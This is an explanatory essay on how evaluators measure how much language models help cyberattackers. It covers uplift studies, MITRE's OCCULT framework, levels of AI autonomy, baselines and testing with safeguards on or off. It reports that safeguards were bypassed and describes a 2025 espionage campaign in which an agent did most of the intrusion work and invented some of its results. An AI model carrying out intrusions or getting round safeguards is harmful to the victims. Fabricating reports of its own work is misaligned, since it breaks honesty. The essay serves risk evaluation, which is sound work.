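# Testing How Much Language Models Help Cyberattackers, Without Producing Attack Material

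## What uplift is and why it is hard to test safely

A language model is a program that writes text and computer code on request. People who attack computer systems can use one much as programmers do, to explain unfamiliar software, find mistakes in scripts or write code. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without one. The model's help can range from answering questions to sharing the work to carrying out an attack alone.

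Developers and governments measure uplift because decisions depend on it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member has published rules for managing severe risks, and that each set of rules names advanced cyber threats. Almost all the thresholds in those rules depend on how much a model would help a human attacker. Past a threshold, the company must examine the model more closely or add protections. Several thresholds require the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but the companies have not agreed on what those words mean, so each uses its own judgement.

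### Phases of an operation and basic terms

An offensive cyber operation is a planned series of actions to enter, control, damage or take data from someone else's computer systems. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, divides such operations into 14 steps. In DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, a report from a research group at the Atlantic Council, the researchers condense them into five phases:

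- Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about possible targets, such as the names of employees and the software a network runs.
- Gaining access: the attacker gets a first foothold, often with a legitimate user's stolen password or through a flaw in software.
- Privilege escalation and lateral movement: the attacker acquires wider permissions and moves on to other machines, which may hold something more valuable.
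- Impact: the attacker does what the operation was for, such as copying data out or encrypting files for ransom.
- Evasion of defences: the attacker hides this activity from the people and software watching for it.

A model may help a lot with one phase of an attack and hardly at all with another. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to look for bottlenecks, the steps attackers find hardest, because help with those steps lowers the barrier most.

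A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker can use. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner did not allow. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Attack material is anything a reader could use in a real attack, such as a working exploit, malicious software or details of an unpatched flaw.

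An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run tools, see the results and continue over many steps. Unlike a chatbot that only suggests commands, an agent can run a command, read the error message and try something else. Evaluators test agents on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are security puzzles on a practice system. The solver has to retrieve a hidden string called a flag, so a computer can mark the attempt. Evaluators also use cyber ranges, which are practice networks of several machines where an agent or a person can attempt a multi-step attack without touching real systems.

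### Uplift as a comparison

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, which they define as measuring how much access to an AI system affects people's performance on a task, relative to a control group. They call "uplift" a misnomer because some studies find no improvement. The effect can even be negative. The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, found that 2023 models were wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off.

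An attacker without the model can still get help elsewhere. The AI Safety Institute compares the model with existing tools such as internet search. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, also counts older AI models among the alternatives. It uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond those alternatives. By this measure, a model that gives excellent advice may add very little risk if an attacker could already get the same advice from last year's model.

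### Capability, willingness, uplift and harm

A report that a model is "good at hacking" can refer to what the model can do, what it will agree to do, how much it adds to what a given attacker could already do, or the harm that follows. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

Capability is what the model achieves when someone competent tries to get the most out of it. NIST tells evaluators to adjust the prompts, improve the surrounding software or train the model further before they trust a low score. Developers often run these tests before they add safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and access rules that limit what a released model will do for users.

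Safeguards govern whether a model complies with a harmful request, but a model can comply and still give a wrong answer. For the AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024), testers scored separately whether a model complied, whether its answer was correct, and whether it completed the task. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) found that leading models usually complied with realistic questions of the kind an attacker might ask, but with only moderate accuracy. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of test tasks for security requests, tries to bring measures of compliance and accuracy closer together by scoring a reply on how much it would reduce the effort still needed for misuse.

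A model's refusal shows little about its ability. The AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that by late 2025 it had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, and that the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. How often a model refuses can also change during a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the researcher's team was still preparing its cybersecurity trial, after an update that the team could not reverse.

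Uplift depends on the person as well as the model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted security challenges, half with AI tools and half without. The difference in how often the two groups completed a whole chain of attack steps was generally too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, the percentage of novices who finished was 18 points higher with AI access, compared with 5 points higher for people with technical experience. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards.

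A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent, running newer models (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour, from simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, for less than $20 in total. The models were newer and could also act on their own, and the retest does not show which change mattered more. It also had no control group, so strictly speaking it measured capability rather than uplift. Still, it showed that the trial's small uplift was not a limit on what AI could add.

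Harm is a further step removed, because it depends on what attackers do with the help and how defenders respond. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that a risk assessment normally covers the hazard, how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be, while a capability score covers only the hazard and part of the frequency. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Researchers had shown that models write such messages well, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. A separate industry count fell sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down, which suggests that writing the emails was not what limited the criminals. These figures predate capable agents, so they can't establish what has happened since. At the time, a real capability had little visible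 effect, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt it.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Sperisen and colleagues note that a test of attack alone leaves this out, so even a correct estimate of uplift to attackers does not give the net effect on security. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that tests of dangerous capability establish how a model's performance on a task changes a credible path to harm. Ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) usually establish whether the model can perform the task.

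### Realism against harmlessness

NIST asks evaluators to put accuracy first "while avoiding harm from measuring dangerous activities". These aims conflict because the most direct way to learn whether a model can write a working exploit for widely used software is to ask it for one, and a successful attempt creates a real exploit. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether agents can find and exploit flaws in 13 open-source mobile applications, using private copies isolated from real users. While building and running the test, the researchers found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. They told the maintainers, and withheld the agents' exploits and run logs when they published the test.

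Publishing a test can also help attackers. *CyberDualEval* acknowledges that malicious users could study it to learn where models' safeguards fail, or practise on its test environments, though it describes this as unlikely. Developers can also use the tasks to train agents if a computer can score the attempts, and *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes an environment of CTF-style challenges for this kind of training. Defenders want agents that find vulnerabilities too, but the training works equally well for attackers. Publication can also make the test less reliable, because once solutions are online, a later model may have seen them in training, and its score may not show what it can work out for itself.

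Security specialists had versions of this argument long before language models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes three, about how to disclose vulnerabilities, how to release the tools that professionals use for authorised break-ins, and how to teach people to use them. Educators have tended to conclude that defenders must learn how to attack, under supervision and codes of conduct. Governments have leaned towards control. For example, a 2013 amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on arms exports, brought intrusion software under the same regime as conventional weapons.

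Evaluators can avoid much of the danger by keeping their tests secret. The AI Security Institute does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, for fear of misuse. But secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that developers' published summaries of uplift studies often leave readers unable to tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a demanding planning exercise.

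The other option is to test something harmless that resembles the real task. For *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon's testers used public question sets and forty published CTFs, which they could run offline without exposing the model to sensitive exploit code. Such tests are cheap and safe, and anyone can repeat them, but it is harder to establish that they measure the right thing. NIST warns that performance on one task may be poor evidence of performance on another, even when the two look related. A researcher preparing a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that if the practice environment is unrealistic, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

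A poor substitute can overstate or understate the danger. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the AI Security Institute in April 2026, explains that the ranges used have no active defenders and impose no penalty for setting off alarms. Success there may overstate what a model could do against a well-defended company. A test can also understate the danger, since attackers may build better software around a model than the evaluators did. Or it may measure the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, studies of how convincingly a model writes have measured a skill that those scammers do not want. A study that finds no uplift on one route of attack also has not ruled out uplift on the routes it left untested.

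The AI Security Institute has made its tests more realistic as models have become too capable for the easier ones. It began in 2023 by probing models through chat. For one early study, specialists at the security firm Trail of Bits broke an attack into separate tasks and judged a model's performance on each, though the institute acknowledged that nobody had compared the results with those of people working without a model. By May 2024 the institute was using capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), and it found that the best models solved more than half of a set written for high-school students but made little progress on those for university students. It then moved to simulated networks, known as ranges. By April 2026 it had one that follows a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and one model had completed all the steps. The institute expects that undefended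 ranges will soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, and plans new ones with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks.

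## Three levels of human involvement and the risk at each

A chat test measures how well a model could advise an attacker, while a practice network is used to measure how far an agent could get by itself. Good advice mostly helps people who can act on it. A capable agent could also help people who can't, or let a skilled attacker pursue several targets at once. To judge risk from a test result, evaluators therefore need to know how much of the work they are assuming a person will do.

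MITRE, the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, makes this assumption explicit in its OCCULT framework (Offensive Cyber Capability Unified LLM Testing). MITRE's *Our Frameworks Shape Solutions* (2025) describes OCCULT as a set of evaluation methods for measuring the cybersecurity threats associated with language models.

### The OCCULT framework

Work on OCCULT began in spring 2024. Marissa Dotter, one of its engineers, said in an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025) that the work began because researchers and attackers had both started to train models for hacking, but there were few ways to estimate what those models could do. Most existing tests were one-offs or covered a specific task, such as solving CTFs.

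Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) wanted *OCCULT* to move beyond all-or-nothing tests. A CTF often gives no credit for partial progress, so a model that nearly reaches the flag can score the same as one that never starts. They write, in a passage quoted in SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats*, that large offensive operations have often needed highly educated operators, teams from several disciplines, mature processes for choosing targets and a well-resourced sponsor. That list is a useful guide to risk because a model makes the most difference where it supplies something an attacker lacks.

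According to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, the framework has three dimensions:

- The area of operation: tests follow the categories of ATT&CK, such as privilege escalation or lateral movement.
- The use of the model: it may serve as a knowledge assistant, take part in co-orchestration or operate autonomously.
- The reasoning demanded: a test may require planning, perceiving the environment, trying again after seeing the result of an action, or generalising from one task to another.

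Tests that cover the same area can measure different abilities. A multiple-choice question about lateral movement tests knowledge that would be useful to a person. A simulated network that an agent has to cross also tests whether the agent can plan, explore and recover from mistakes. MITRE's researchers have used both question sets and a simulation called CyberLayer. They warn, in another passage quoted by SC Media, that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient".

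A knowledge assistant answers questions while a person does the work. For example, a model might help research and draft a deceptive message that a person then sends. In autonomous operation, a person sets the goal, and the model plans and acts without further help. Co-orchestration lies between these. Cyber Security News, describing OCCULT, uses the term for a model working with a platform such as Caldera, MITRE's software for imitating attackers. Here the term also covers a model that shares planning and execution with a person, because the best-known real campaign worked that way.

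Other researchers divide the range of human involvement differently. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to using AI in security work, adapts a scale for self-driving cars. It has six levels, from 0, where people do everything without computational tools, to 5, where AI handles every task in all conditions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) starts at 0 with systems that only make recommendations. A chatbot that advises a person would be at Level 2 in *CAI Fluency* but Level 0 in the survey. A level number therefore means little unless the evaluator names the scale.

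### Four types of attacker

The same model can be worth a lot to one attacker and very little to another. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, describes four types of attacker by their skill and how they use language models:

- Technical non-experts know very little about the field. They hand over planning, the making of attack tools and troubleshooting.
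- Junior practitioners have moderate experience. They use models to fill gaps in their expertise and to automate some steps.
- Expert operators use models for tools, automation and reconnaissance, and so get through more work.
- Nation-state teams have specialists and resources. They build models into their existing systems, which lets them operate on a larger scale.

Irregular calls the effect on non-experts "enabling", because a model lets them do something they could not do before. The other three types could already attack, and a model makes them faster or more productive. The distinction matters for estimating risk because enabling adds new attackers, while acceleration increases how much existing attackers can do.

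Conventional attack tools have mostly sped up skilled operators, because an operator has to understand such a tool and adapt it to the target, which keeps most beginners out. Irregular argues that a model could fill gaps in a person's knowledge during an attack. A study that recruits only experts would miss this effect, while a study of novices would miss gains among experts, such as being able to attack twice as many targets with a model.

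The four types are a proposal, and Irregular gives no figures for how many attackers belong to each or how much each gains. Real groups may contain people of several types.

### Planning, execution and correction

The levels differ in who decides what to do, who does it and who notices when something has gone wrong.

| Level | Planning | Execution | Correction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge assistant | A person, with advice from the model | A person | A person |
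| Co-orchestration | Shared between the model and a person or other software | Shared | Shared, though a person often has the final check |
| Autonomous operation | The model, towards a goal that a person has set | The model | The model |

A knowledge assistant mainly supplies knowledge the attacker lacks. The attacker still has to ask the right question, carry out the answer and notice when it is wrong. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices appeared to gain more on the easiest chain, but participants almost never succeeded at the harder challenges even with AI tools, as Sperisen and colleagues note. Advice may be enough to get a beginner through an easy attack but not a hard one. One might have expected junior practitioners to gain the most, since they have enough experience to use advice and enough gaps in their knowledge to need it. An expert already has most of the knowledge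 and mainly saves time looking things up.

Co-orchestration relieves shortages of skill and time, because the model carries out some of the steps. Attackers can also make up for the model's weaknesses by stepping in when it fails. Irregular observes that models often do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own errors. *A Survey on Agentic Security* likewise identifies planning errors and loss of context as the main ways offensive agents fail.

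Software can make up for a model's other weaknesses. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a toolkit called Incalmo that converts a model's ideas about an attack into exact computer commands. With this toolkit, models without special training in cybersecurity succeeded in multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines.

A low score for autonomous operation therefore doesn't rule out a high risk from co-orchestration, because a model that fails alone may still be dangerous with a partner that covers its weak points. Experts and state teams will probably benefit first, since somebody has to build the surrounding software and know when to overrule the model. Less skilled attackers could benefit later if they obtain a finished toolkit.

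Autonomous operation also reduces the human attention an attack requires. Gianpaolo Russo, who works on OCCULT with Dotter, told Infosecurity Magazine that "human attention bottlenecks" limit the scale of attacks. Russo expects that if agents took over the detailed decisions, operators would work at a strategic level and pursue several targets at once. That would help a state team that is highly skilled but short of people.

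For a non-expert, the same agent would also supply the missing knowledge and skill, so the person would only have to choose a goal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on AI export controls, argues that work that once needed teams of experienced operators can now run continuously and in parallel for fairly unsophisticated people who rent a capable model. Sperisen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their retest with agents, although their evidence comes from practice challenges. Autonomous operation could therefore enable new attackers and greatly increase the output of the best ones, while advice alone seems less likely to do either.

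### Documented cases

Until 2025, most known misuse of language models was assistive, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. People still ran the operations and used models to write better phishing messages, develop malicious software faster, translate text and research targets.

Attackers kept using models this way after agents arrived. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 69% of these attackers had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malicious software, while only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. Although 80% had misused Claude Code, an agent that could act for them, the group used Claude far more for preparation than for work inside a victim's network.

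This was starting to change by the end of the period. Guru and colleagues gave each attacker a risk score based on their profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of attackers with a score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. More people of low or middling skill were using models in live operations. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their sample also includes only people Anthropic caught, and only accounts with enough detail to classify.

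Researchers' systems are much more independent than this. *A Survey on Agentic Security* places 39 of 47 offensive systems at its Level 3, where they largely run without human approval. Researchers often build such systems to find out how far autonomy can go, so the count is a poor guide to how criminals work. Few of the 35 defensive systems in the survey reach Level 3, because most have limited authority and need a person to approve their actions. Attackers don't need that approval, and the survey raises the concern that offensive agents are becoming autonomous faster than defensive ones.

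#### LameHug

In July 2025, Ukraine's national cyber emergency team reported on LameHug, malware that queried a language model during the attack. Infosecurity Magazine attributes it to APT28, a Russian group. Russo said it was the first publicly documented malware with a language model built into its operation.

People scripted all the control in advance and used the model only for low-level tasks. Russo called the operation "fairly primitive" and thought it was a trial run. The MITRE team had already built a nearly identical prototype in its laboratory.

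LameHug counts as co-orchestration because a model and other software shared the execution, but the model had no part in the planning. It is also hard to see what shortage of human skill or effort the model relieved, since people who could script the whole operation could probably have written the low-level parts too. Russo's account suggests that the arrangement instead made the software harder for defenders to recognise, a benefit that a scale based on human effort does not capture.

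#### The espionage campaign of 2025

The model did far more of the work in the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, disclosed it that November and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

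According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attackers built a framework around Claude Code and delegated an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work to it. The agent worked through the phases from reconnaissance to data collection and documented its own activity. People stepped in at a few decision points. The attackers broke into a small number of the targets.

The agent also overstated its findings and invented some results, so the attackers had to check its work by hand. Woodward and Rogoyski regard this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous operations. Under a strict definition, then, the campaign was co-orchestration in which the model did most of the execution. Guru and colleagues nevertheless describe Claude Code as an autonomous operator in the campaign.

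The figure of 80 to 90% is Anthropic's own estimate, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that cybersecurity critics were sceptical of it. Even if the figure is accurate, the model's share of the work may not include the hardest parts. A model might do nine routine steps out of ten while a person makes the one decision that determines whether the attack succeeds. The attackers would then save a lot of time but need an expert as much as before.

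The figure also doesn't measure uplift, since nobody knows how far the same group would have got with its own staff and ordinary tools. Woodward and Rogoyski cite independent analysts who found the tools unsophisticated and largely open source, and who thought the orchestration and the volume of activity were new. This fits Irregular's description of a nation-state team, which could already attack and uses models to do so on a larger scale. The case is weaker evidence that a beginner could have done the same, because the group had to build the framework and then recognise which results were false.

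### Problems with the scale

In the three levels, planning, execution and correction pass from the person to the model together, but a model can take over some of these without the others. In LameHug, people did the planning and a model did some of the execution. With Incalmo, a model does the planning and software carries it out. Irregular is concerned about a model guiding a minimally skilled person through a complete attack. The model would be doing the planning and troubleshooting, so an evaluator who classed it as a knowledge assistant because the person carries out every step would underestimate how much it contributes.

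An attack can also run without a person and still not be autonomous. *CAI Fluency* distinguishes automation, in which a system carries out predefined tasks without human intervention, from autonomy, which requires the system to adapt to situations that nobody programmed it for. By this definition LameHug was automated, since its operators could leave it to run only because they had settled the plan beforehand.

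A single campaign can also involve several levels. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk attackers used models both to prepare their attacks and for hands-on work inside the networks they had entered. An attacker might ask a model for advice while preparing, split the reconnaissance work with an agent, and leave the last phase to people. The levels work better as descriptions of a phase than of a whole campaign, because a single label would hide where the model helped most.

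Despite these problems, the division of labour helps show risk that a list of attack methods misses. The group behind the espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 of the techniques in ATT&CK, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers and fewer than several low-risk ones. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Technical skill correlated about as weakly with the rest of the score (0.28).

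The espionage group stood out because it used an agent to link the phases of an attack. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entry for this, or for an agent that changes course by itself mid-operation. OCCULT's areas of operation follow ATT&CK, so they have the same gap. OCCULT can tell such a campaign from an ordinary one only through its separate dimension for the use of the model.

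The 54 attackers who used a model for lateral movement averaged 56.4 out of 100 on Guru and colleagues' score, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. This difference is not independent evidence that harm increases with each level, because the model's contribution is part of the score. Guru and colleagues also say that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

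The espionage campaign involved little human work and failed against most of its targets, but its successful intrusions included government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that the attack activity of the models of that time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. An expert who quietly follows a model's advice could do more damage to a well-chosen target than an agent that alerts the defenders.

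The target's own security also matters. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software, and they conclude that AI did not yet let attackers into systems with sound basic security. That may not last. They also report Anthropic's finding that a preview of its strongest model, working without human help, had discovered critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

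Automating more of an attack reduces the human time each attempt takes, which can matter more than the success rate. A human team that fails against nine targets out of ten has wasted most of its time. If an agent does nearly all the work, those failures take little of the team's time, and it can move on to the next ten targets.

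## Setting the question: which attacker, which step, compared with what

The same score can make a model look harmless or dangerous, depending on choices evaluators make before the test. They have to choose which attacker and which step of the operation to consider, what to compare the model with, and whether to leave its safeguards on. They also have to decide what result would worry them, preferably before they see the results.

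### The attacker

The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with the worst plausible outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and working back to a detailed scenario. The scenario covers who is attacking, which weakness and techniques they use, which phases the attack goes through and how much damage it does. It also includes the skills, tools and money the attacker already has.

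Developers mostly worry about attackers with little skill. The Forum notes that developers' thresholds rarely cover skilled, well-funded groups, which may gain less from a model at first but could do the most harm. It leaves open how to weigh a modest gain for many novices against a gain that lets one group attack on a large scale.

Evaluators also have to define "beginner". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, set lower and upper limits on what its beginners could know. Without an upper limit, a few experts in the beginner group could hide how much a model helps real beginners. Recruiting this way is slow. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, checked by hand the roughly 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 usable teams.

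### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

After choosing an attacker, evaluators must decide which steps to test. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that AI's main danger in this field is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

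To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, together with Google's records of other incidents. They then picked seven typical attack chains that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- Phishing.
- Malware, meaning malicious software such as ransomware.
- Denial of service, which overwhelms a service so that legitimate users can't reach it.
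- Man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties.
- SQL injection, which abuses the way a website passes requests to its database.
- Cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit.
- Zero-day attacks.

Next they looked for bottlenecks, using Lockheed Martin's seven-phase model of a cyberattack. The phases are reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious software or exploit), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (communicating with the compromised machines), and actions on objectives, such as stealing data.

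The researchers drew up a first list of bottlenecks from records of past breaches. To check it, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert estimated the working days and expenses for every phase of two attacks, assuming that a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI tools. The researchers converted the days to dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

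Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and averaged 36% of the cost. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%. Delivery averaged 8% and installation 3%. Actions on objectives averaged $525,000, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds, so a single attack can dominate the average in a sample this small.

The survey's imaginary attacker is a professional, so it shows what slows a capable team down. It fits novices less well, because they might be unable to do a phase that takes an expert two days. The experts also had detailed descriptions of what the original attackers did, so their estimates may leave out some of the work of deciding what to do.

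Finally, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 CTFs aimed at the bottlenecks. The challenges came from a private library owned by the company Pattern Labs, so a model was less likely to have seen them in training. Some required the model to find and exploit a flaw in one service, while others tested whether it could avoid detection or reach a goal in a simulated network. The model tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, could run up to 30 commands per challenge.

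The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy, 4 of the 28 medium and 1 of the 12 hard. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made small errors in commands or kept trying minor variations of a generic approach. The researchers concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly made attacks faster and larger. They also thought that existing tests did not cover evasion enough.

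These are success rates, but the theory is about costs, and solving 40% of the evasion challenges does not mean that evasion costs 40% less. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring time saved and combining such measures into a "cost differential score", but they published only solve rates and a chart of potential savings.

The scores are now out of date, more so than the method of choosing what to test. By November 2025, a later Google model had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for cyber uplift, though not the danger level itself, in tests that included eight challenges from this benchmark, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The AI Security Institute found that in 2023 models could complete tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience, and that in 2025 they first completed tasks that typically require ten years.

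### An invented example of costs

In an invented example, an attack takes 100 working days. Model A cuts the work of the delivery step by 80%, while Model B halves the work of preparing the attack tool.

| Step | Days without a model | Days with Model A | Days with Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Preparing the attack tool | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Delivering it | 5 | 1 | 5 |
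| Working inside the network | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 96 | 70 |

Model A would do better in a test of its own speciality, but it saves the attacker only 4 days, compared with 30 for Model B. The saving equals the step's share of the total time multiplied by the proportion of that step's time the model cuts: 5% × 80% = 4% for Model A, and 60% × 50% = 30% for Model B. Even a model that reduced delivery time to zero would save only 5%. And if an attacker can't prepare the tool at all, faster delivery doesn't help.

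The result can reverse with a different attacker. If a group builds the tool once and uses it against ten targets, it spends 60 days on the tool and 40 days on each target, or 460 days in total. Model A now saves 40 of those days, while Model B still saves 30. Rodriguez and colleagues call such gains in speed and scale "throughput uplift". An evaluator interested in throughput may need to test a step that would hardly matter in a single attack.

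Bottlenecks also move. In the single attack, once Model B has halved the work of making the tool, working inside the network takes as long as making the tool. An evaluator who kept testing only tool-making would miss a later model that sped up the work inside the network.

### The comparison

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word does not specify a study's design or what it measures. A figure for uplift means little until the evaluator says what the model was compared with. Suppose people using a new model complete 60% of a set of tasks. The table, again with invented figures, shows how much the uplift can vary with the comparison.

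| Comparison | Tasks completed in the comparison | Uplift in percentage points | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10% | 50 | The model's whole contribution |
| Web search | 25% | 35 | What it adds to public information |
| Existing security tools | 40% | 20 | What it adds to an attacker's usual equipment |
| An earlier model | 55% | 5 | What the new release adds |

Comparing people who use the model with people who have no help is simple, but it overstates the danger because real attackers have the internet. Web search is a better baseline for novices, and the Frontier Model Forum gives it as an example of a baseline for controlled trials. But search engines now show AI-written answers, so people in the web search group may also be getting help from AI. Evaluators have to decide whether to block those answers and should report their decision.

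Security tools are a sensible comparison for practitioners, who would use them anyway, but a poor one for novices who don't know how to operate them. The group with the model should also have whatever resource the comparison group has. Otherwise the test measures whether the model can replace that resource, even though an attacker would use both.

An earlier model is the easiest comparison, because evaluators can run the same automated tests on both models without recruiting anyone. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. The increase shows rapid progress, but not how much either model would help a person who already has a search engine and ordinary tools.

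Comparing each model only with the last one can also hide a large change. If ten successive releases each add five points, attackers gain 50 points in total, but each comparison shows only five. A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harms that attackers could not already cause without advanced AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise measures additional harm against a world without generative AI.

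A fixed baseline overstates what a new model adds, because it counts help that attackers can already get from other models. Google accounts for this later, when it decides whether to release a model. If a similar public model has few protections, Google considers the added risk of releasing its own model low. An evaluator can report both comparisons, since a fixed baseline shows how much AI as a whole has changed what attackers can do, and a recent baseline shows what a particular release would change.

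### Safeguards on or off

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it could do for an attacker who bypasses them or obtains a copy without them, while testing it with safeguards on shows what a user could get from the released product.

Testers have reason to turn safeguards off, because safeguards may fail after release. The AI Security Institute bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model. If a company plans to release the model for anyone to download, OpenAI's rules suggest that testers should also try training it further, as an attacker could.

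Evaluators may want to leave a model's safeguards on during testing, because a score without them may overstate the help most attackers would get from a well-protected service. However, the result holds only until somebody finds a new way around the safeguards. Outside evaluators may also have to test with safeguards on, because they usually depend on the developer for a version without them.

Many developers test models both with and without safeguards. Google first assesses the risk a model would pose without protections, then the risk that remains with them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test before adding safety measures, after adding them, and again as close to release as possible, in case late training has changed the model. Comparing results on the same tasks also shows how much the safeguards achieve, if the evaluator changes nothing else.

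Amazon's tests of Nova Premier mixed the two questions. The model answered security questions better than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but was no better at CTFs. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* took this as a sign that greater knowledge had not made the model more able to carry out attacks. But the content filters were on, and in one challenge they stopped the model after it had outlined a correct approach. The testers suspected that safety training, rather than a lack of knowledge, explained some other failures. The score is therefore reasonable evidence about the filtered product but weak evidence about the underlying model. Refusals caused the same problem in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues.

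### Success and the level of concern

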